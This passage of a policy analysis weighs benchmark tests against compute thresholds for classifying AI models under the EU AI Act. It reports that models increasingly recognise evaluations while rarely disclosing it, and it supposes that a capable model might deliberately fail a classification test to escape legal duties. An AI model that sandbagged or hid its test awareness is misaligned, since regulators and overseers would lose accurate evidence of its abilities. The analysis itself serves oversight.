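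A model has to recognise a test before it can treat it differently, and some models now usually recognise tests. In tests by the same institute, which IAPS cites, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported more broadly that AI systems are losing some of the properties that let people monitor them.

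These figures need careful reading because some evaluations test how a model behaves, for example whether it would deceive its user. A model that suspects it is in such a test may behave better, but its suspicion doesn't show that it would get sums wrong. Suspicion probably matters less for a chemistry question, which looks much the same in a test as in a student's homework, than for a staged scenario.

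Still, a classification test creates a reason to fail that ordinary benchmarks do not. A high score brings legal duties and perhaps restrictions, and a model could learn this from public documents in its training data. Officials could not assume that a low score meant low ability, because a highly capable model might have failed deliberately. They would have to look for other signs, such as an unexpectedly large improvement after fine-tuning on a few examples.

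A model that recognises a capability test may underperform on it, but it cannot change how much compute was used to train it. Companies can deliberately stay below a threshold based on either measure, for instance by using distillation to reduce the compute count.

### Prompts, tools and a broken result for R1

In the table of 33 models, DeepSeek-R1 ranks 31st, between two much weaker models. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, ranks fifth. R1 got 7% on GPQA Diamond and V3 got 55%. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that R1 kept using up its token allowance before it submitted an answer.

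At least one other entry is odd: Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73% on MATH level 5, slightly above o1-preview. That score can't reflect its ability, and may be one of the few missing results that the study filled in by statistical estimation. The study presents the table as a demonstration with known faults, so these errors don't refute the method. But they occurred even though experienced evaluators worked on the study, and under a benchmark rule a similar error at a company or in Brussels would decide which duties a provider has.

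The proposed instructions would prevent some of this. They specify that the model reasons step by step, sees no worked examples and, on most benchmarks, takes the test three times. They don't set a token limit, the setting that ruined R1's result. For tasks that need an agent, they suggest a minimum set of tools for running commands and editing code.

How many tools to allow in a capability test is partly a legal question, because the Act classifies models, and a web browser or a calculator belongs to the system around the model. Burden and colleagues point out that a language model without any interface is an "inert matrix", so testers have to add something to it. They want officials to set a list of permitted additions in advance and use it for every model, but they don't specify what should be on it. A test with few tools would understate what customers can do with the model, while a test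 with many would partly measure the tools.

Training compute doesn't depend on how anyone prompts the model, but only because it excludes everything that happens after training, including the tools and long answers that make a model more useful. That makes it stable without making it a more accurate measure of capability.

### Choosing where to draw the line

Both studies leave the final choice to the authorities. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that by July 2025 o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. Their table includes neither model, but it does include o1-preview. With o1-preview as the reference, only two of the nine would have stayed in the class.

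The Act doesn't specify the cutoff for "most advanced". The term could cover two models or nine, and testing can't determine which. The compute threshold of 10^25 was also a choice, so this objection doesn't favour either measure.

A benchmark threshold could be more awkward to set in practice, though, because officials who choose a reference model from a ranked table can see which companies they are regulating. With a compute threshold for future models, they don't know exactly which ones will cross it. With GPT-4o as the reference, Europe's best-known developer missed the threshold by a few science questions and was exempt. Every six months, companies just above the line would have a strong reason to lobby for a different reference model or benchmark.

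Leaving the choice to companies would be worse. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" means, and that decisions such as when to stop testing shape a model's safety profile without anyone having to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Publishing a cut-off with reasons would make the classification choice similarly visible, and Burden and colleagues recommend that officials consider publishing their cut-off.

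### High scores and danger

Even a perfect measure of general ability would miss some dangerous models. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a companion study by one of Hobbhahn's co-authors, gives the example of a model that is below the frontier on general tests but still helps with cyberattacks. Vanschoren proposes supplementing capability benchmarks with safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful behaviour, such as answering requests for help with a weapon.

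He would again test in tiers, starting with cheap tests of general ability, manipulation and loss of control for every general-purpose model. Only models that scored well on ability, showed a warning sign or were meant for high-risk uses would go on to more expensive tests for particular dangers.

Vanschoren acknowledges that safety benchmarks are immature. Tests for cyberattacks are fairly well developed, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Fixed tests also go out of date as models advance, so he also proposes having experts attack the models.

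The proposal also has a legal difficulty, because Article 51(1)(a) mentions only high-impact capabilities. A bad result on a safety benchmark could not place a model in the upper class under that provision. The Commission could consider the result when deciding whether to designate a model, but it would still have to find capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the leading models. Compute is at least as poor a guide to danger, since a model that refuses to help an attacker can take as much compute to train as one that agrees.

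### Tests need a finished model

The Act requires providers to notify before training ends, and usually before it starts, when there is no model to test. A benchmark rule could therefore replace the compute threshold for deciding which models belong in the category, but it could not trigger early notice.

The law could use both a compute threshold and capability tests. A provider would notify the Commission based on planned compute, as it does now, and then run a standard set of tests on the finished model. A clearly low score would remove the model from the class, and a high score would add a small model that nobody had notified. Models near the cut-off would need further review, since a few lucky answers shouldn't decide the classification. Providers could also prepare a rebuttal more easily because they would know which evidence counts.

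The cost to companies would be modest. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark as too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days to set up and run. Most developers already run such tests for their own announcements. Officials would bear the greater burden, because they would have to choose new benchmarks twice a year, check suspicious results and defend the cut-off in court.

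### No official move so far

The Commission could adopt such a test by delegated act, without reopening the Act. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have proposed one, which is consistent with the low priority it reportedly gave the systemic-risk criteria at the start of the year.

The AI Office has been working on testing for a different purpose. Uuk reports that the Office presented a review of technological developments at a meeting on 16 November 2026, covering models' capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The Office has also published a report on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be.

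On 27 November, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations". In these, independent evaluators study the risks over an extended period, with access similar to an employee's, including to a provider's internal models, staff and documents. The workshop will discuss who should qualify as an evaluator, how long they should stay and what they may publish. Such access could be far better than a set of test questions at revealing that a model is hiding its abilities. But the call concerns models already in the systemic-risk class and does not propose using the results to decide which models belong there.
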